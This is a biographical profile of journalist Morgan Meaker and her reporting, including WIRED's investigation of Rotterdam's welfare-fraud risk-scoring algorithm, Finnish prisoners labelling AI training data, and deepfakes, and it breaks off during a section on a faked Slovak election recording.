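# Morgan Meaker: a journalist's reporting on technology and AI in Europe

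## From human rights reporting to WIRED's Europe beat

Morgan Meaker is a London journalist who has written about human rights, technology and business in Europe. She spent several years as a freelance reporter, often covering minorities and people in poverty, before working as a senior writer at WIRED, the American technology magazine, from 2021 to 2024. Bloomberg News hired her in January 2025. Her stories about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to be about people with little say in how others use it, such as welfare claimants whom governments use software to check for fraud and women whose faces strangers paste into pornography.

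A few terms recur in this work. A risk-scoring algorithm is a program that estimates how likely people are to have a given trait, such as having broken benefit rules, and ranks them accordingly. Many such programs are built with machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from examples, known as training data, rather than having a programmer write them. Often somebody has to mark or classify the examples first, which is called data labelling. A clickworker is a person paid to do small online tasks of this kind. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

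### Early reporting

Meaker has a master's degree in international journalism from City University London, though it is unclear when she finished it. By April 2015 she was writing for the New Statesman, a British political weekly. The magazine lists four articles under her name, two of which are versions of the same report.

*Gentrification in Brixton* (Meaker, 2015) is a memoir of sorts. It starts at a party in Clifton Mansions, a south London block that the council was clearing of squatters. The squatters are wrecking the building and bottles are coming down into the courtyard as Meaker makes her way along the wall, hoping to leave before the police arrive. Four years later she returns to ask who gained and who lost from the change in the area.

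Meaker also reported on elections. For *How has Britain's most deprived community fared under the coalition?* (2015), she went to Jaywick, a seaside settlement in Essex. In 2011 the government's indices of deprivation had ranked one part of it, Brooklands, as the most deprived area in England. Brooklands is a road of one-storey holiday chalets from 1928, and Meaker found cracked walls, potholes and rubbish on the verge. The first person she introduces is an unemployed man of 42, on crutches, drinking a beer outside the post office before ten in the morning. He said he had been on a hospital waiting list for months and would have voted for Ukip, the anti-EU party that had just won the local by-election, if someone had helped him get to the polling station.

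A Conservative councillor told Meaker that the government had made "an enormous amount of effort" in Jaywick. The secretary of the residents' association disagreed. She said the government had provided no money and had only promised some in the last few months. Energy companies had put in the double glazing and heating, she said, and the district council was behind the plans for new homes. Meaker also reported from Speke, on the edge of Liverpool, where child poverty in the wider ward was 42 per cent but a resident gave Ukip no chance. Without Speke, a reader might have concluded that deprivation leads to Ukip votes.

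This reporting is loosely connected to the later technology stories. An index of deprivation ranks places to show where help is needed. The risk-scoring algorithms that Meaker covered at WIRED have a nearly opposite purpose, ranking individuals so that officials can decide whom to investigate. But in both cases the state reduces people's circumstances to a position on a list, and a reporter has to talk to those people to find out what the position means.

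### Minorities, exile and a plan for south London

Over the next few years Meaker worked as a freelance foreign correspondent. The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, has an undated profile of her from this period. It says she reported human rights stories from European and North African countries for outlets including Al Jazeera English, Reuters and the BBC. Her author page at Prospect, a British monthly, describes her as "specialising in human rights and minorities". It lists six articles, including two on Romani art and culture, two on the far right online, and one on refugee politics and public art in the German city of Kassel.

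The Council of Europe profile is mainly about SOUF, a training project Meaker devised. It was to run journalism courses through state secondary schools in south London for teenagers from black and minority ethnic backgrounds. SOUF was also meant to operate as a local news outlet and creative agency, so that trainees could learn through paid work. Meaker wanted to change the usual route into British journalism, through unpaid internships and expensive master's degrees. She had taken such a degree herself. The Council of Europe describes the project's aims but reports no results, so it is unclear how far the project got.

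The most substantial of Meaker's early articles is *China's missing million*, published in the New Statesman in August 2019. It covers the detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people in the Xinjiang region of western China. Human rights groups estimated at the time that between one and three million Uyghurs and other Muslims were detained. Meaker could not report from inside the camps, and she writes that nobody knows what happens there, so she based the article on interviews with relatives abroad.

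The first of them, Aiziheer Ainiwaer, lives in Belgium. His father, a 57-year-old teacher who liked to do impressions of pop stars, had belonged to the Communist Party for 30 years and, according to his son, never prayed, but he went into a camp in April 2018. Arfat Erkin, a 22-year-old student in the United States, cut his calls home to a few words after he heard of the detentions because he feared endangering his parents. By 2017 he and his parents had deleted each other from social media. In August 2018 a family friend told him that his mother was in a camp and his father in prison. He still did not know why, though it might have been because of their education or because he was abroad. Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur American activist, had less doubt about the reason for her own relative's disappearance. Her sister, a retired doctor, vanished six days after Abbas spoke about the camps at a Washington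 think tank.

The relatives had only thin, second-hand information, and Meaker presents their explanations as guesses. She is firmer on the law, citing Sophie Richardson, then China director of Human Rights Watch, who told her there was "literally no legal basis for these detentions". She also discusses a claim by a vice chairman of Xinjiang's government that more than 90 per cent of the "students" had gone home. Dolkun Isa, president of the World Uyghur Congress, called this a complete lie, though he could say only that he had seen no evidence of large releases. His mother had died in a camp at 78, and he learned of it three weeks later. Other Uyghurs responded with a hashtag asking China to prove the 90 per cent figure, and posted the names of missing relatives.

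Technology is a minor part of this 2019 reporting. Meaker mentions a "far-reaching surveillance programme" in half a sentence, as one item in a list of policies that also includes a ban on the Uyghur language, and does not explain how the programme works. Phones and social networks come up more often, both as the way news gets out (usually through WeChat, the Chinese messaging service) and as something families learned to fear. Readers who know her only from WIRED might expect surveillance to be the main subject.

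Another, slightly shorter version, *Mourning the missing millions*, is on the New Statesman's website, dated June 2012. The date must be wrong, since the events in it are from 2018 and 2019. An author's note at the end lists Meaker's fields as foreign affairs and human rights.

### Deepfakes before WIRED

Meaker was already writing about AI three months after the Uyghur report. Prospect's *It's not male politicians who edited "deepfake" videos target* (2019), which the magazine lists among her articles, came out on 12 November, during a British general election campaign. That morning a think tank, Future Advocacy, had released fake videos of Boris Johnson and his opponent, Jeremy Corbyn, endorsing each other, to warn about what deepfakes could do to elections. Meaker argued that deepfakes had not yet had that effect, and that the harm they were already doing was in pornography. The misleading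 political clips then in circulation were ordinary edits, such as a recording of the American politician Nancy Pelosi slowed down to make her sound drunk.

Her main evidence was a count by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam cyber-security start-up, which had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double the number of the year before. Pornography made up 96 per cent, and all of that targeted women. Nearly all the women were entertainers. Giorgio Patrini, Deeptrace's chief executive, said this was because a convincing fake still needed video of the person or hundreds of photographs, which are easy to find for celebrities. He also said that five years earlier only professionals and researchers could have made such videos, but now a student who knew a little programming could make a fairly realistic one after a few weeks. People who could not program could pay a freelancer. Earlier that year, an app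 called DeepNude had offered to "undress" photographs of clothed women.

From this Meaker argued that women without a public profile would be next. Her one example was Noelle Martin, an Australian law student whose face someone had put into pornographic videos. One case is little evidence, but the forecast has held up well. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which studies disinformation, links advertising "nudify" apps on mainstream social platforms have risen by more than 2,400 per cent over two years, and what once took technical skill is now a cheap consumer product. EDMO also cites an estimate that 98 per cent of deepfake videos are pornographic and that 99 per cent of those show women, which is close to what Deeptrace found in 2019.

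The article's treatment of politics and pornography as separate concerns has aged less well, because women in politics turned out to be exposed to both. The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024) covered a study that found such images of nearly 16 per cent of the women then serving in the US Congress. It also quotes a warning that women without the resources of a member of Congress would be very unlikely to get the fakes removed as fast. Meaker's own later coverage of elections included a 2023 report on a faked recording in Slovakia.

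One passage resembles her later work more than the statistics do. In February 2018 Pornhub had said it would remove deepfakes as soon as it learned of them. Meaker found fakes of famous actresses that had been on the site for months, some with more than a million views. She had taken much the same approach to the councillor in Jaywick and the official in Xinjiang, comparing an institution's account of itself with evidence from the people affected or, in Pornhub's case, from the site itself. Pornhub's claim was easier to test because anyone could look at the site.

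### Digital rights, the Telegraph and the prizes

By this time her job description had changed. Her profile at The Correspondent, the English-language sister of the Dutch news site De Correspondent, is titled *Morgan Meaker*. It labels her "Journalist, digital rights" and lists her subjects as human rights and digital politics. According to the profile, she was one of Forbes magazine's 30 Under 30 in media and marketing in 2018, and in 2019 she won technology journalist of the year at the Words by Women Awards in the UK. She won the technology prize in the year of the Uyghur report, while she was still a freelance and two years before she joined WIRED.

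Meaker's next employer was very probably The Telegraph, the London daily. Roush (2024), in *Wired senior writer Meaker is departing*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, calls it "The Telegram" and says she was a technology reporter and then a business reporter there before joining WIRED. The notice also runs the names of several other outlets together without spaces, which suggests nobody proofread it closely. A second notice two months later has the same wording, but it was apparently copied from the first and doesn't independently confirm the name. Roush gives no dates for the job, which most likely fell around 2020, since Meaker was freelancing in 2019 and at WIRED in 2021.

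Meaker's third award dates from her time at WIRED. The biography *Morgan Meaker*, published by the Canadian news organisation National Observer, says she "won the top prize at the BSME Awards in 2023", which are run by the British Society of Magazine Editors. The society's list of winners of that year's main awards, BSME (2023), does not include her, but those awards are for editors, art directors, columnists, covers and launches, not reporters. She may instead have won one of the society's separate Talent Awards. The design magazine Dezeen (2024) mentions nominations there for best video team and best newsletter, and judging by those categories, a writer's prize would fit among them. Which prize she won, and whether the society itself called it "top", remains unconfirmed.

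### Covering Europe for WIRED

Meaker joined WIRED in 2021. Roush described her as "covering innovation across Europe," and National Observer as covering Europe and European business from London. Neither of these brief descriptions singles out AI. The one article that National Observer lists beside her biography is about Léna Lazare, a climate activist who considers sabotage and property destruction legitimate tactics, and it has no obvious connection with AI.

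National Observer names one AI project, "Inside the Suspicion Machine", a series on risk-scoring algorithms in welfare that Meaker worked on as part of a team. It dates from 2023, as do her stories on data labelling in Finnish prisons and on the Slovak recording. All three involve AI, but the first is about a business that sells software to governments, the second about a labour arrangement, and the third about an election. This range is roughly what one would expect from a reporter who covered Europe and its companies and came to AI through them.

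It is unclear how much of her time at WIRED Meaker spent on regulation. Neither Roush nor National Observer mentions it, and their descriptions of her work are general. As a reporter on European technology companies, she could hardly have ignored the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it came into force in August 2024, a period that coincides almost exactly with her years at WIRED.

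It is also unclear whether AI was central to the job from the start. The deepfake article shows that Meaker was covering the subject before 2023, but her known AI stories for WIRED cluster in that year, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, when technology reporters everywhere were writing more about AI. AI was probably one part of a wide beat, and she covered it more as it became bigger news. Her work from 2021 and 2022 could still change that conclusion.

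On 15 November 2024, Roush reported that Meaker was leaving WIRED after three years. Eleven weeks later, Roush (2025) reported in *Bloomberg hires Meaker as Weekend senior writer* that Bloomberg News had hired her for its new Weekend edition. Roush does not mention what Meaker would cover there.

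## Reporting on the companies that sell welfare-fraud detection

In March 2023 WIRED published four articles about the software that governments use to look for welfare fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the non-profit newsroom and WIRED worked together for six months on the articles, one each about the technology, the people it affected, the politics and the business. National Observer calls the series "Inside the Suspicion Machine", but that is the title of the technology article, which examines a risk-scoring algorithm from Rotterdam in detail.

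Meaker is the sole author of the business story, "The Fraud-Detection Business Has a Dirty Secret", according to *How to Investigate an Algorithm*, a reading list by Couts and Mehrotra, a WIRED editor and a WIRED data reporter. The technology story has five other authors, according to a citation in *Code and Consequences* by the law professor Michele Gilman (2026). The credit for the Rotterdam analysis therefore belongs to other people, mainly at the newsroom that had begun the work long before WIRED joined. But the analysis is an unusually detailed study of the kind of system Meaker wrote about, and one of the companies in Meaker's article is Accenture, the consulting firm that helped build the Rotterdam model.

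### The Rotterdam algorithm

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine-learning model to help decide which of them to investigate. Lighthouse Reports published a long methodology explaining how the model worked.

The model used 315 facts and judgements about each person. Some were details a welfare office would be expected to hold, such as age, gender, marital status and neighbourhood. Others were more unusual, including the length of the person's last relationship, how many times they had emailed the city and whether they played sports. The judgements included caseworkers' opinions, even comments on people's appearance.

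The training data came from past investigations and labeled each person as fraud or no fraud. The fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, so a claimant who forgot to report a change in income could count the same as one who hid it.

The software built 500 decision trees from these examples. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (here up to nine) in which each answer determines the next question, and the person receives a value at the end. The software built each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, then combined the 500 values into a score between 0 and 1. Because the questions depend on earlier answers, becoming a parent could raise one person's score more than another's.

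Officials ranked every recipient by score and investigated those near the top, about 1,000 people a year on average. Some only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits, where investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes, presumably to see who lived there. Small errors could lead to a cut in benefits, a large repayment demand or the loss of all benefits. Feathers wrote in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, a column for The Markup, that the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. That overstates the algorithm's role, since a high score led to an investigation and any cut came afterwards.

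### How the reporters tested it

The reporters sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam gave them more than any other city. It released the source code, the list of variables, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After months of negotiation, and facing a possible court case, it also released the finished model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But the city had accidentally left the underlying rows of data, without names or phone numbers, in the file with the charts. It later asked the reporters to delete the data, but they had decided to keep it for the analysis and delete it after publication.

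With the model in hand, the reporters could run experiments on it. They counted a score as high-risk if it fell in the top tenth, as the city did, and used two definitions of fairness. The simpler one, statistical parity, requires that

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man).

The stricter one, controlled statistical parity, requires the same equality between women and men who are alike in every other respect.

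To test the second for gender, the reporters made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, changed nothing else, and ran both through the model. The average score was almost 0.02 higher in the female copy. This difference was small, but it made women 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth, which was what mattered to claimants. In the original data, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, because other differences between the sexes partly hid the effect. Women may have had better Dutch, for instance.

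Age, the model's most important variable, mattered far more. Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest people scoring highest. Yet the training data included just 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

Ethnicity was not an input, but about 20 of the inputs concerned language. When the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor, about 2.2 times as many people crossed the high-risk threshold as when they set it to good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. But Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were under-represented in the high-risk group, so the test is better evidence that the system penalised poor Dutch than that it penalised every migrant group.

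The penalties also added up. When everyone in the data was recorded as a migrant mother, more than 26 per cent crossed the threshold, over five times the share when everyone was recorded as a single Dutch man.

These tests can't show whether the model was wrong about the groups it scored highly. If young people break the rules more often, an accurate model will give them higher scores. The city withheld the fraud labels, so the reporters could not check whether women with high scores had broken the rules as often as men with the same scores. Even the labels would have been an imperfect guide, because they partly reflected whom the city had chosen to investigate. Some past investigations began with anonymous tips, and others targeted a whole group, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

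The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. About 21 per cent of a random sample had broken some rule. If the 50 per cent refers to the share of investigations that found something, roughly two in three investigations of people the model selected would still have found nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the performance data for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Gilman writes that the city's documents showed it to be no better than random selection, which is a harsher assessment than the city's figure.

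Rotterdam accepted the main findings. It told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had led to similar conclusions, and that it had changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. It agreed that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but added that some Dutch-born residents also have poor literacy. It defended the aim of the checks, saying that the sooner the city notices a change in someone's income or household, the less unpleasant the outcome for that person. The methodology includes no reply from Accenture.

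Some later accounts credit the investigation with ending the system. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after the report. By then, however, it had been on hold for about two years. They also argue that the city could have found the biases by examining the model's categories before using it. This seems right at least for language, where the problem was visible from the list of inputs.

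### Meaker's article on the vendors

Meaker, who had covered digital rights before joining WIRED, wrote about the companies that sell these systems. According to Lighthouse Reports, her article ranges from Indiana to Belgrade and covers multinationals such as IBM and Accenture as well as two small firms, Totta Data Labs in the Netherlands and Saga in Serbia. It links them to many failures, large and small. Couts says the main problem is secrecy. Companies sell proprietary algorithms to governments as a sure way to catch cheats, and people the software flags cannot find out how it works or why it flagged them.

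Gilman cites Meaker's article for an estimate that welfare automation was worth $440 billion worldwide in 2021. The figure apparently covers welfare automation in general, so it is a poor measure of the fraud-detection business. The fraud contracts that Gilman lists are much smaller. One of the larger ones, between the US Department of Labor and the data company LexisNexis, was worth $528 million.

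Vendors have a reason to make fraud look common. Lighthouse Reports found that consulting firms, which often sell the algorithms, have put fraud at nearly 5 per cent of benefit spending, while some national auditors estimate between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent. Estimates vary with the country and with what counts as fraud. The British government's latest figure is 2.2 per cent, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer to an MP. In a clearer example, described by Gilman, a congressional committee found that ID.me, which checks identities for American unemployment schemes, had exaggerated fraud without any basis while seeking more contracts.

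### Can governments supervise what they buy?

The general argument against this kind of outsourcing is that it leaves officials unable to tell whether a system works or to explain its results to a claimant. The agency buys an algorithm because it has nobody who can build or assess one, and the vendor treats the code, and sometimes the test results, as trade secrets. When the system fails, officials and the vendor can blame each other.

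Gilman's article is a useful test of this because it has separate evidence from the United States, much of which supports the argument. For Rotterdam, it relies on WIRED's own reporting, so it isn't an independent test there. When asked for records on Fraud Detect, a Thomson Reuters product, the District of Columbia's welfare department had no documents about tests of the product's accuracy. Feathers reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained contracts that required a vendor to deliver validation tests, but agencies stalled or said the results were confidential when the group asked for them.

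In 2013 Michigan introduced a $47 million system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims, and laid off a third of its unemployment agency's staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. MiDAS generated fraud accusations against more than 40,000 people in under two years. The state's auditor reviewed over 22,000 of its decisions and found that 93 per cent involved no fraud.

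Some of the accused sued the vendors. A federal court held that two of the companies could count as part of the state for constitutional purposes because they had worked so closely with officials. Both then settled, for $120,000 and $60,000, so no court decided whether they were liable. Gilman points out that this reasoning has a perverse effect, because a vendor under close government supervision may have to respect claimants' right to a fair process, while one that sells a finished product and has little further contact with the agency probably does not. Qian (2026) suggests using negligence law to make such systems fairer in Britain.

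Indiana, which Meaker's article also covers, is a better example of the blame problem than of problems with algorithms. In 2006 the state gave a group of companies led by IBM a $1.34 billion contract to handle benefit applications. The contractors lost documents and wrongly refused people benefits, and the governor cancelled the contract in 2009. The state and IBM sued each other, and a judge found that "both parties are to blame", though the courts eventually awarded Indiana $78 million. A clause in the contract prevented claimants from enforcing it. Many of the failures Gilman describes came from call centres and lost paperwork, and none involved risk scores.

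Rotterdam fits the argument less well. The city had the source code, a handbook for its data scientists and a new version of the model every year. The code included a script to test whether the model selected too many people of a particular age, gender, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had never used the script, which a vendor's secrecy cannot explain.

The problem also affects systems that agencies run themselves. Denmark's benefits administration has its own data-mining unit, yet Copenhagen takes forward only 13 per cent of the cases the unit flags. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI Social welfare Funders Briefing* (2025) quotes Amnesty International's 2024 criticism of the Danish system, which was about mass surveillance and the loss of privacy. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that CNAF,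 the French family benefits agency, told reporters it had never audited its model for bias. Expertise probably helps an agency to supervise an algorithm, but only if the agency uses that expertise to look for problems.

Gilman accepts that fraud needs to be stopped. Thieves took an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic. According to Gilman, most of them belonged to organised groups using stolen identities. A model that scores genuine claimants on their family life and language skills would do little to catch them.

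### Welfare algorithms in 2025 and 2026

Governments have kept using and buying such systems, though they now face more challenges in court. Michigan hired the consulting firm Deloitte in 2023 to replace MiDAS, and by mid-2025 the new system was a year late and $20 million over budget. In South Africa, the High Court has ruled that the automated vetting of applicants for an emergency grant is unconstitutional. The government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). That system checks eligibility rather than scoring people for fraud, but South Africa also has a dispute over outsourcing. May's *Digital Profiteers (Part 3)* (2026) belongs to a series on the country's grants, and earlier instalments covered the fees that banks and other private companies charge to verify recipients.

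CNAF's algorithm is much larger than Rotterdam's was. Every month it processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, is one of 25 organisations asking France's highest administrative court to ban the algorithm. Low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a person's score. The French ombudsperson told the court in October 2025 that the algorithm was discriminatory, and the campaigners obtained an internal CNAF study that they say acknowledged this. CNAF published the current source code in January 2026, after previously refusing to. At that point the campaigners expected a hearing in the spring.

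Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. A member of staff then decides whether to pay. Trendall (2026) reported in April, in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The department did not say whether this was more than the model had cost.

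The department has also compared the model's referrals with what staff decided afterwards, which the reporters in Rotterdam could not do. The model referred foreign nationals more often than British ones, but staff rejected referred requests from both groups at about the same rate. Requests from people aged 35 and over were also more likely to be referred, but those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department promised to retrain the model, and a spokesperson told Trendall that it was "three times better at identifying fraud risk", but did not say what it was being compared with.

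In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals the department had upheld and how the results differed between groups. The department replied in a written parliamentary answer that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, so the MP received none of the figures. The reply is compatible with Trendall's report, because the advances model sends requests to staff who decide whether to pay them.

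## Two 2023 stories and the replies to them: prison data labelling in Finland and a faked recording in Slovakia

In September 2023, six months after the welfare-fraud series, WIRED published Meaker's "These Prisoners Are Training AI". It is about Metroc, a Finnish start-up whose search engine helps construction companies find new building projects. Chang (2023) summarised the story that month in *Tech@Work*, a column on an American labour-law blog. Metroc wanted a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to read local-government documents and news articles and identify which building contracts were still open to bidders. The model needed a lot of labelled training data, and Metroc recruited some of the labellers in prison.

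### Why Metroc went to the prisons

AI companies often send data labelling to countries where wages are low and many people know English. OpenAI used a contractor whose Kenyan office paid some workers as little as $1.32 an hour, as Taylor notes in *Long hours and low wages* (2023). Metroc could not do the same because its documents were in Finnish. Only about five million people speak Finnish, and most of them live in Finland, where wages are high.

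In Min's *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers to improve accuracy* (2024), a Euronews report, Metroc's founder, Jussi Virnala, explains how he got round this. He had been a summer trainee at the Ministry of Justice ten years earlier, so he rang a contact at the prison agency, where people were "immediately really excited about it".

In April 2022, the two sides agreed on a one-year pilot, according to the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*. The pilot covered four prisons, with 12 workstations in total. Prisoners first studied the basics of the construction industry, such as the phases of a typical project and the companies involved. To produce training data, they then read documents and answered questions, such as whether a text included an approved building permit or whether the client had already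 chosen a contractor.

The operation was small. At Hämeenlinna, a women's prison and one of the four sites, 11 prisoners took part in the first year. Metroc's own staff, including Virnala, also label documents because the prisons cannot supply enough labour.

### The earlier project with Vainu

Finnish prisons had tried data labelling three years before with Vainu, a company that sells a database of information about businesses. Newcomb (2019), in *Finland Is Using Inmates to Help a Start-Up Train Its Artificial Intelligence*, reported ten workstations in the prisons of Helsinki and Turku. Satu Rahkila, who worked on the project at the prison agency, described it at a conference in Cyprus that May, and the slides, *Prisoners Involved in the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), give more detail about the work than anything the agency has published on Metroc.

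Vainu's software collected thousands of Finnish texts a day from news sites, company websites and social media. Prisoners read the texts and answered questions such as whether an article was about a company acquisition. Several people answered the same question so that one person's mistake would not spoil the data. In another task, prisoners marked organisations in green, places in yellow, people in red and job titles in violet. The right colour depended on context. Helsinki is usually a place, but in a sentence about the city hiring 1,000 summer workers it is an employer, so the prisoner had to mark it green.

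For security, the computers ran in kiosk mode and opened only Vainu's program. Each had a sealed SIM card that connected only to approved addresses, and Vainu disabled the USB ports. The company could see every completed task but not who had done it.

### Pay

The prisoners who worked for Metroc earned €1.54 an hour, according to Taylor. In Min's report, a prisoner who used the name Robin said the pay had started at €3 a day and risen to €4.62. A session usually lasts three hours, with a break, which at €1.54 an hour comes to €4.62.

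Taylor considers this a way of cutting costs. He argues that Metroc would have struggled to find Finns outside prison who would label data for a fraction of the average salary, so it turned to people with less choice. Pia Puolakka, who managed the prison service's digital projects, told Min that the pay was fair because it was the same as for any other prison work and prisoners do not pay for food or housing.

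Both points can be true, because the low rate comes from the prison system and is unrelated to AI, but it also made the work affordable for a company like Metroc. Neither Taylor nor Min says how much Metroc pays the prison service, so it is hard to tell how affordable the work was.

Some older evidence on pay comes from Tuukka Lehtiniemi and Minna Ruckenstein of the University of Helsinki, who studied prisoners labelling data for an unnamed AI firm, very likely Vainu. Their paper appears in Kaun, Velkova and colleagues' *In the Shadows of the Digital Economy* (2020), a set of conference papers on hidden labour. The prisoners received €4.26 a day, slightly more than for packaging work, and had freely chosen the job from several. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein write that, from the firm's point of view, prison labour was "a strike of genius" because it was cheap and no competitor had thought of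 it.

### What the prison service wanted

Labelling appealed to the prison service partly for practical reasons. It can be done inside a closed prison, takes little space or equipment, and is quick to learn, so people on short sentences can do it. In *Smart Prison*, an article about the service's digital projects, Puolakka says it was meant for prisoners who cannot do physical work or cannot work alongside others. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein report that officials in the earlier project had in mind women held in men's prisons, sex offenders and young prisoners, all of whom are difficult to place in an ordinary workshop.

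The other reason was rehabilitation. Finnish prisons try to keep life inside as close as possible to life outside, which increasingly requires a computer. A year into the pilot, *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence*, published by the Prison and Probation Service of Finland, listed digital skills, reading comprehension and concentration among the benefits. Some prisoners had gone on to take a basic online course about AI.

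The claim about digital skills seems doubtful, at least in the Vainu project, because the computer opened only one program. Someone who spent months using it would have become used to a screen, which may matter to a person who is afraid of computers, but would not have learned to send an email or apply for housing online. According to Chang, some of the people Meaker quoted doubted that the work taught any skills. Better reading and concentration seem more plausible, since the job consists almost entirely of both. Robin described the work as "boring" and a way to earn money and pass the time, but also reported having learned what AI was and "got some rhythm" in everyday life.

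### Lehtiniemi's reply to the story

Lehtiniemi, one of the people Meaker interviewed, later replied to the story in *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?* He thought it did a good job of connecting the Finnish scheme with the usual labelling work in poorer countries, the shortage of Finnish speakers and the prison system's own motives, but he objected to its tone. Every Finn in the story spoke positively about the project, he wrote, yet the overall impression was of a "looming threat".

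Lehtiniemi was particularly unhappy with a comment from a researcher at Human Rights Watch. The researcher accepted that the Finnish data might be uncontroversial for now, but said "we have to think about the precedent it sets", and asked what would stop companies from sending traumatic material to prisons for labelling if they came to see prisoners as an untapped pool of labour. Lehtiniemi replied that the rules that stop companies from making prisoners handle toxic materials with their bare hands also apply to work on AI. He said a Finnish prison is a place that technology companies "cannot transform to their liking".

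This is fairly convincing as a description of Finland. The prison service agreed with a specific company on specific tasks, which were about building permits. Chang thinks the arrangement is potentially exploitative, but says the content is not traumatising in the way the labelling work for ChatGPT was. The scheme also has little room to grow. Finland has only about 3,000 people in closed prisons, and Lehtiniemi told Min that companies that needed a lot of Finnish data would "have to look elsewhere than the prisons".

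But the Finnish precedent could influence other countries, where Finnish rules don't protect prisoners. Finnish officials told Min that other European countries had asked for advice on the AI work and on digital prisons. The United States imprisons at least ten times as many people per head as Finland, and some American prisoners already digitise newspapers and yearbooks for state archives, according to Kaun and colleagues. Lehtiniemi's reply does not cover what might happen there.

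Language probably limits the danger somewhat, because a company that needs English speakers can already hire cheaply in Kenya or the Philippines without negotiating with a prison authority. The temptation to copy Metroc should be greatest in rich countries with small languages of their own. Several of these are Finland's neighbours and have similar ideas about prisons.

Rules are useful only if outsiders can tell whether the prison keeps them. Oğuz Alyanak, an anthropologist at the Fairwork project in Oxford, which studies working conditions, made this point to Min. He would not comment on the Finnish case itself, but said that a strictly regulated environment can also keep problems at work out of public view. In Min's own interview, for example, the prison service passed the questions to Robin and translated the answers. The answers still included the word "boring", so the service was evidently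 not removing every complaint, but a prisoner with a serious grievance might hesitate to send it by that route. Lehtiniemi also wants close monitoring of AI in prisons. He and his colleagues were doing some of this monitoring, which gave him better access than most journalists would get, though that access depended on the prison service.

### What happened afterwards

The University of Helsinki announced a study of the Metroc scheme in 2023. Researchers were to watch the work and talk to supervisors and prisoners to find out what each side got from it. Ruckenstein had given a talk on prison labelling the year before. Her abstract, *Friction in data labour* (Ruckenstein, 2022), calls the labelling a local variation on "ghost work", the low-paid human labour behind services that look automatic. She thought it showed that high-tech development could go together with humane penal policy, but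 also mentioned "eventual disconnects". It is unclear whether anyone has measured the effect of the labelling on prisoners' lives after release.

The nearest later evidence is about computers in prison more generally. For *Incarcerated People's Limitations of Digital Agency and Re-entry into Digitalised Society*, Järveläinen and Rantanen (2026) carried out 37 interviews between 2021 and 2023 at a Finnish women's prison where every cell has a laptop. They do not name the prison, but its 100 places and the laptops' arrival in March 2021 match Hämeenlinna. They asked interviewees to respond to the statement that digitalisation "significantly eases" a prisoner's return to society and break with crime. In the 15 interviews with prisoners, two responses were positive, seven negative and six in between. Of the 22 staff responses, 17 were in between, often because of the word "significantly".

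The women complained mainly that digital services had no effect on whether someone stopped offending and that access to them was too limited. The prison allowed only approved websites, and staff had to help and supervise women who used outside services. The women were more positive about the idea that such a prison could teach the skills needed for a life without crime, which seven responses supported and only one rejected. These responses are not about data labelling, but if a laptop in every cell produces such mixed opinions, a few hours a day answering questions about building permits is unlikely to do much more.

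The Metroc scheme was still running in September 2024, well past its original year. Whether it has continued since then is unclear.

### The recording in Slovakia

Meaker's "Slovakia's Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy", published in WIRED on 3 October 2023, met a similar complaint about alarmism, though this one was about the press as a whole. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, cites the story but misspells her name as "Maeker, M." in its reference list.

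Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake audio clip appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, the leading pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss election fraud with a well-known journalist. Both quickly said it was fake, but the clip went viral.

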